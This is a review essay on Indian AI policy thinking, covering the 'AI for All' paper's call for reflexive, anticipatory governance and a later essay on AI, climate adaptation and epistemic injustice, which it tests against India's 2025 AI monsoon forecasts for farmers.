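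Regulators had also acted on the data problem before the workshop met. The European Commission's *Commission clears Bayer's acquisition of Monsanto, subject to conditions* (2018) lists digital agriculture among the areas where the companies had to make concessions. MacDonald's *Mergers in Seeds and Agricultural Chemicals* (2019) explains that Bayer sold its rival BASF most of its seed businesses and its digital farming business, which was developing field-by-field information on soil, weather and crop performance. The sale made the feared combination less likely, but it did not stop a seed company from advising its own customers.

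Dependence also varies among farmers. ETC Group cites estimates that small farmers save at least 90 per cent of their seed themselves or get it from neighbours. Farmers who save their own seed have some protection from a supplier's advice. But the market for bought seed is concentrated, and two companies held 40 per cent of it in 2020, according to AgroPages.

### Building a capacity for reflexiveness

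Aneja, Mathur and Reddy want Indian institutions to develop "reflexiveness", the capacity to question the aims and assumptions behind a technology while people are still developing it. They set out five elements:

1. Policymakers should study the social side of AI along with the technical side.
2. They should work out several plausible futures and plan for the long term, although politics rewards quick results.
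3. Governments and companies should pay for social research on AI, which gets little money compared with engineering at the Indian Institutes of Technology.
4. Ministries should work across departments and run experiments that start from the needs of users.
5. The public should deliberate on a technology early, for instance in consensus conferences, where lay citizens question experts and then write recommendations.

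The ideas come from earlier arguments about nanotechnology and genomics. In the older linear model, scientists invent, companies sell, and governments deal with the harm afterwards. In 2002, the American scholars David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed that social researchers instead assess a technology in "real time", alongside the laboratory work. Guston and others developed this into anticipatory governance, which means discussing a technology's social effects before its design and use are hard to change. In Europe, a similar approach became known as responsible research and innovation.

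Most of this experience comes from rich countries with well-funded public laboratories. Citizens can influence research more easily when their own government pays for it. Foreign companies make many of the AI systems that Indians use. An Indian citizens' panel has little influence over how those companies design their systems, but it could have more influence over whether an Indian ministry buys one.

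### Is early debate worth the delay?

Public deliberation takes time, and AI changes quickly. The paper praises India's telecom regulator for letting citizens comment on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all content alike. This precedent is fairly encouraging about speed, since the regulator opened its consultation in March 2015 and banned discriminatory data prices in February 2016. But that question was narrow and had a yes-or-no answer, unlike the question of what AI should do in Indian schools.

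It is also hard to debate effects that nobody can foresee. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that while a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know what is wrong with it, and that by the time they know, change is expensive. The authors anticipated disputes over consent and biased data but did not discuss software that writes fluent text or produces convincing fake video, which became a major public concern within a few years. Still, people can discuss some things without a forecast, such as who may switch a system off and how to appeal against its decisions.

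The most serious of these objections is that delay harms the poor. If a screening program can find tuberculosis in a district with no specialist, each month of consultation means missed cases. Aneja, Mathur and Reddy reply that vulnerable people also suffer most from badly trained AI. They want research, experiments and regulation to proceed together, and they do not call for a moratorium. But they also want researchers to be able to assess the social issues before AI is widely deployed, which implies some waiting. They offer no way to weigh the harm from waiting against the harm from going ahead.

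A sensible rule would be to debate a system more when its mistakes would do more harm or be harder to reverse. A nurse can use a screening program as a second opinion while researchers compare its results with laboratory tests. Software that can stop a family's rations needs much more scrutiny before it is used, since the family may go hungry before an appeal succeeds.

### The later policy labs

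FES announced six policy labs with Tandem in August 2019. FES and Microsoft Research were partners in a lab on democracy in Bangalore, according to *Policy lab on AI & Democracy*, an undated notice from IT for Change, an Indian digital-rights organisation that sent two people. Participants discussed how algorithms affect political participation and access to welfare, and which questions needed more research. The notice reports no conclusions.

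Microsoft's part in this is slightly awkward, since *AI for All* had warned that technology companies were gaining too much influence over policy. A company can take part without making the decisions, and its engineers know things that officials need to learn. But invited experts, whoever they work for, are a poor substitute for the wider public that *AI for All* aimed to involve.

In *Exploring the Potential of AI to Usher in a New Governance Paradigm*, Aneja, Gupta and John (2025) consider how governments in Asia and the Pacific could use AI itself to involve citizens in making policy. They warn that weak digital infrastructure and unrepresentative data will hold some countries back. Unrepresentative data was already a complaint in 2018, but it matters more here because a government that uses AI to summarise public opinion may overlook people missing from the data.

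### What India did instead

On governance, the authors argue most firmly that ethics codes let companies claim to regulate themselves and cannot replace legal remedies for harm. More tentatively, they suggest audits of training data, outside review of algorithms, checks on what a system produces, and a regulator that tests AI before sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

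India has mostly taken a different approach. In March 2024 the IT ministry told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested AI models to the public, then dropped the requirement within about two weeks. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommend no separate AI law for now and rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments, with "innovation over restraint" as one of their principles. They also recommend that companies publish transparency reports and provide ways for people to complain, and they propose a national database of AI incidents. This is closer to the self-regulation that the authors distrusted than to the approval system they floated. Medicine is a partial exception, because India regulates medical software as a device.

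The ministry published an earlier draft for public comment in January 2025. Written comments mostly come from organisations with the staff to write them, and a data-included woman without a phone is unlikely to send one. In February 2026 the government hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first summit in its international series to be held in the global South, which gave poorer countries a more prominent place in the discussion. But deliberation among citizens about which AI systems they want is not yet a regular part of India's AI policy.

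### The assumption that general AI was distant

In 2018 the authors called general AI "a thing of the distant future", a common view at the time. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. General AI no longer seems distant, though people disagree about whether to call these systems general AI.

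The arguments about prisons, consent and seeds do not depend on that assumption. Even simple software can learn from biased arrest records. Newer models probably make the consent problem worse, because they can connect scattered facts about a person without a specially built tool.

Pre-market approval depends on knowing what a product is for. A regulator can test a medicine because its maker says which disease it treats. But a hospital, a moneylender and a police station can all use the same general AI model, so a single test before release would reveal little about any of these uses. The regulator would have to examine particular uses, and there are far more uses than models. Accountability also becomes harder to assign. The paper asked whether the developer, the designer, the deployer or the government should answer for harm, with systems that classify and recommend in mind. When an AI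 agent carries out a long task, it may take a harmful step that none of the four chose.

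## AI, climate adaptation and local knowledge, from 2021

Mathur's only known text on AI since he founded Transitions Research is *AI, Climate Adaptation, and Epistemic Injustice*, a CASTAC essay he wrote with Angelina Chamuah and Hema Vaishnavi Ale. Its web address dates it to July 2023, two years after he left Tandem Research. CASTAC describes Ale as an anthropologist and research associate at Transitions Research, and Chamuah as working independently on the social and political side of AI. The three do not say who wrote which part.

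His other recent work is about climate, consumption and cities. The Observer Research Foundation published his article on sustainable consumption goals for rich countries in September 2023, and its *Climate Goals* pages list one from March 2024 on women in India's clean energy transition. According to The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), the Panaji living lab's themes include water, mobility and "data-driven governance and planning", which may or may not involve AI.

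### Two kinds of epistemic injustice

The essay applies the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice. In 2007, Fricker described it as a wrong done to someone "in their capacity as a knower" and distinguished two forms of it.

Testimonial injustice happens when people believe a speaker less because of prejudice about who she is. Suppose a fisherwoman warns engineers that a new sea wall will wash away the next beach. They do her this injustice if they ignore her because she is poor but would have listened to a consultant who said the same thing.

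Hermeneutical injustice happens when people cannot make sense of their own experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks the concepts for it. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's unwanted advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could not explain why she had left, because the term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use.

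Philosophers had already applied the idea to climate policy without AI. Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Epistemic injustice in Climate Adaptation*, set out five conditions for an epistemic injustice and argue that the neglect of Indigenous knowledge in adaptation plans meets them. Mathur, Chamuah and Ale cite a similar case from Rio de Janeiro, where risk mapping led disproportionately to the clearance of favelas. They thought AI would make an existing problem worse, for three reasons:

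1. AI systems depend on large datasets, such as satellite images and weather records, and much local and traditional knowledge does not fit into them.
2. Most machine-learning systems are opaque, so only a few specialists can question them.
3. Companies and laboratories in rich countries build tools to work at scale, while adaptation differs from place to place.

### Conflict forecasts and precision farming

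One of the essay's two main cases is ViEWS, a Swedish machine-learning tool that estimates the probability of violence in African countries and regions up to 36 months ahead, including conflict driven by drought. Mathur, Chamuah and Ale take their criticism of it from an article by Jose Antonio Ballesteros Figueroa. They argue that wrong predictions could send aid to the wrong places, and that even good ones could leave communities with less support for judging their own risks, making them dependent on the tool.

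The other case is precision farming in India, where companies use data to advise farmers on what to plant and how. The essay relies on S. Ali Malik, who argues that such advice, combined with contract farming and data-based insurance, deprives farmers of skills and makes them vulnerable to debt and dispossession. *AI for All* had raised a similar worry about Bayer and Monsanto.

Neither case is strong evidence about AI and adaptation. ViEWS forecasts violence, and the essay names no community that came to depend on it. In the farming case, a contract or a loan could ruin a farmer whether or not software was involved. Mathur, Chamuah and Ale show how these harms could happen, but not how often they do.

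### Do forecasts displace what farmers know?

A much larger test came in 2025, when India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The weekly text messages gave the probability, up to four weeks ahead, that continuous rain would begin locally. A farmer who plants after the first showers can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows. Farmers usually rely on past knowledge and word of mouth, according to the University of Chicago (2025), whose researchers worked on the programme.

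In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, the forecasts' designers, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), argue that nobody should send out a forecast that is worse than farmers' own expectations. They therefore built a statistical model of those expectations, which starts from past monsoon onset dates and updates the expectations as the season goes on.

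For an area around 18 degrees north, the historical record gives a 9 per cent chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. A farmer still waiting for them on 26 June can rule out the years in which they had already started. The figures imply that only about a fifth of years remain, so the chance for the coming week rises to 42 per cent.

Aitken and colleagues then combined this model with two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the AIFS of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The combination gives the AI models more weight when they are likely to be right, mostly in the near term. At longer lead times, the AI models did not reliably beat the expectations model, so by the researchers' own rule their forecasts were not fit to send out alone. In tests on 2000–2024, the combination's Brier score, which measures the error in stated probabilities, was about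 15 per cent better than the expectations model's one week ahead. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted to four weeks. In tests on 1965–1978, it was smaller and lasted to three weeks.

The researchers built a simple form of farmers' knowledge into the forecast, and the forecast improved. That counts against the idea that AI must push such knowledge aside. But they reconstructed the "farmer expectations" from rain gauges and did not ask farmers what they expected. The model accounts for the rain not having come yet, but not for whatever a farmer concludes from the wind, the soil or the behaviour of birds. Aitken and colleagues accept that they could not feasibly include every farmer's private information. This supports the essay's first point, since they included only the local knowledge they could compute.

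Whether a forecast adds to local knowledge or replaces it also depends on the person reading it. Aitken and colleagues distinguish farmers who combine a forecast with what they already know from farmers who take it at face value. The first group gains from any new information, but farmers in the second gain only if the forecast is better than their own judgement, so one with an unusually good feel for her land could end up worse off.

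The messages left the decision to the farmer. They gave probabilities because the forecasters could not know who had irrigation or a relative with a salary. A 30 per cent risk of a false start to the rains may be acceptable to a family with other income and far too high for one without.

Local knowledge comes from past weather, and climate change makes the past a poorer guide. The essay doesn't discuss this weakness. In 2025 the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled, leaving much of central India dry for almost three weeks. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) found that both AI models predicted this pattern in forecasts that started on 20 May. A farmer who relied on the usual dates, or on news of early rain in the south, could easily have planted too soon. This was only one season, though it was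 a hard one to predict.

It is less clear how farmers used the messages. Google says in *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (2025) that the messages helped farmers adjust when and what to plant, but the 38 million figure includes everyone who received them, whether or not they changed their plans. Aitken and colleagues propose judging forecasts by whether farmers who understand them correctly change their decisions, which is reasonable because yields in a single year depend on luck. But a farmer who drops a reliable local sign because a government message seems more authoritative has also changed her decision. To detect that, researchers would need to record what farmers expected before the message arrived, then compare both those expectations and the forecast with the actual date.

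### Opacity and missing concepts

Mathur, Chamuah and Ale argue that hermeneutical injustice is "written into" AI because most machine-learning systems are black boxes. This applies Fricker's concept too broadly, because a farmer who cannot see how AIFS produces a forecast can still say what her situation is. She knows that the ministry sent her a prediction she cannot check. The developers cannot fully explain the system either, and nobody would call them victims of an injustice. The older physics-based models, which run on supercomputers, were just as inaccessible to her. She lacks access and perhaps a way to complain, which are serious problems but not hermeneutical injustice.

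Crop insurance can come closer to what Fricker meant. Suppose an insurer pays only when rainfall drops below a threshold, and a farmer loses her crop to a run of hot nights in a year of normal rain. If neither she nor the insurer has a name for that kind of loss, she may be unable to explain what went wrong. Publishing the formula would not help her, because it does not include heat. Opacity and missing concepts can therefore occur separately and need different remedies.

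People can also test a black-box model without understanding how it works. Masiwal and colleagues compared six AI models with Indian rain-gauge data and found them generally overconfident, which the combined forecast then corrected. They could test the models with public code on data going back to 1965, before the period that most developers had used for training. One model, FuXi-S2S, was not public, so they could test it on only three years of unseen data, and this lack of access was more of an obstacle than the model's complexity.

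Still, it took a team of scientists to do this. If a message gives a 30 per cent chance of rain and it rains, that doesn't show that the forecast was bad. A farmer sees only one monsoon onset a year, so she might need decades of messages to find out whether the forecasts are good. Probabilities let her use her own judgement about planting, but they make it harder for her to judge the forecaster. The essay's complaint that only an elite can question these systems is more convincing than its use of Fricker.

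### Tools built elsewhere

The monsoon programme is close to what the essay warned about. It uses models from Google and a European weather centre across much of rural India, and their developers trained them to reduce errors over the whole globe, using rainfall data with known shortcomings. Even so, Masiwal and colleagues found that most of the models they tested in India's core monsoon zone forecast the onset date about two days more accurately than the historical average did, up to 15 days ahead. Most lost this advantage in longer-range forecasts.

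The models needed a good deal of local work before they were useful. The researchers chose a definition of onset that suits planting and checked it against the Indian weather service's gauges. Researchers from IIT Bombay and the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore helped evaluate the models, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. Masiwal and colleagues still tested the models at a coarse scale, on grid cells more than 400 kilometres across.

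The essay's third point would be fairer if it said that a foreign model can work well where people have the data and staff to adapt it. India is unusually well placed to check such a model, because its weather records began decades before the data used for training. Other countries may find this harder. *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, an article on the news site SciDev.Net, reports plans to extend the approach to 30 countries within two years. That expansion resembles the "garage" that NITI Aayog imagined in 2018, and would test the essay's argument better than India did.

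In *Problematising AI for Climate Action as a Global Practice*, Safir and Sharma (2025) found that technology companies from the global North lead the use of AI for climate action. Bhanye, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the New Colonialism of Climate Data*, argues that systems such as flood models and vulnerability indices are mostly designed, funded and governed by institutions in the North, and often marginalise the knowledge of the people at risk.

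Masiwal and colleagues are more hopeful. Some poor countries' one-day forecasts had been worse than rich countries' seven-day forecasts, partly because conventional models need expensive computers. Open AI models need far less computing, so a national weather agency could run several itself. Both views may be right, since an agency can run Google's model without having any influence over how Google trains the next one.

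Some Indian researchers would rather build their own models. At a session in February 2026, Amit Sheth described the Indian Research Organisation's plans for small, "hyper-local" models of extreme weather, according to Digital Watch's *Survival Tech Harnessing AI to Manage Global Climate Extremes* (2026).

### What participation would involve

Mathur, Chamuah and Ale think AI could help people make decisions, but they want the communities that have to adapt to take part in planning, with planners drawing on their knowledge and values. They ask experts to be humble and borrow the phrase "patient eye of love" from the philosopher Iris Murdoch.

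This gives a ministry little guidance, because the three authors do not say who should take part, at what stage, or who decides when a model's output conflicts with what villagers think. Villagers also disagree among themselves. A landowner with a well can risk relying on early rain in a way that a tenant with borrowed seed cannot, and the landowner is more likely to speak at the meeting.

Farmers had some say in the monsoon programme, mostly over wording. The non-profit Precision Development led the message design and tested messages with farmers, as it recounts in *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025). Focus groups helped the designers express probabilities clearly. This was useful, but it involved farmers as readers of a forecast rather than as possible sources of knowledge about the weather.

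Lupin (2023), in *Farming knowledge*, looks at climate information services in Africa and argues that taking part can itself lead to the objectification and exploitation of farmers. Researchers who collected farmers' signs of rain to improve a forecast would be including local knowledge, but they might also be treating the farmers as unpaid sources of data. The farmers would need some control over what happened to the data, and the essay does not discuss how they could get it.

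Mathur's organisation, Transitions Research, has experience with participation outside AI. In 2024 it ran exercises in Panaji to help the city develop a vision for its climate goals, according to Goa Climate Party's *Visioning Workshop for Climate Action*. It is easier for residents to describe the kind of city they want than to help design a weather model, but describing it could help them decide what they want the model to forecast.

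### Digital Futures Lab on AI and climate

Aneja's network has also taken up AI and climate, with more emphasis on data and institutions. In *Counting Climate 2035*, a brief funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, Aneja, Mathew and colleagues ask how the collection and governance of climate data in Asia might change over ten years, and what that would mean for AI. Mathur, Chamuah and Ale ask whose knowledge counts in the first place. The two questions are connected, because better rules for sharing datasets cannot help a village whose knowledge and experience were never recorded as data.

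Digital Futures Lab has also applied foresight to climate. At Science Gallery Bengaluru's public workshop *Building Resilient Climate Futures*, Dona Mathew and Sasha John had participants look for early signs of change and use them to imagine climate futures. Mathew also studies participation and the environmental costs of AI, according to the Goethe-Institut. Mathur and his co-authors do not discuss the energy and water that AI consumes.
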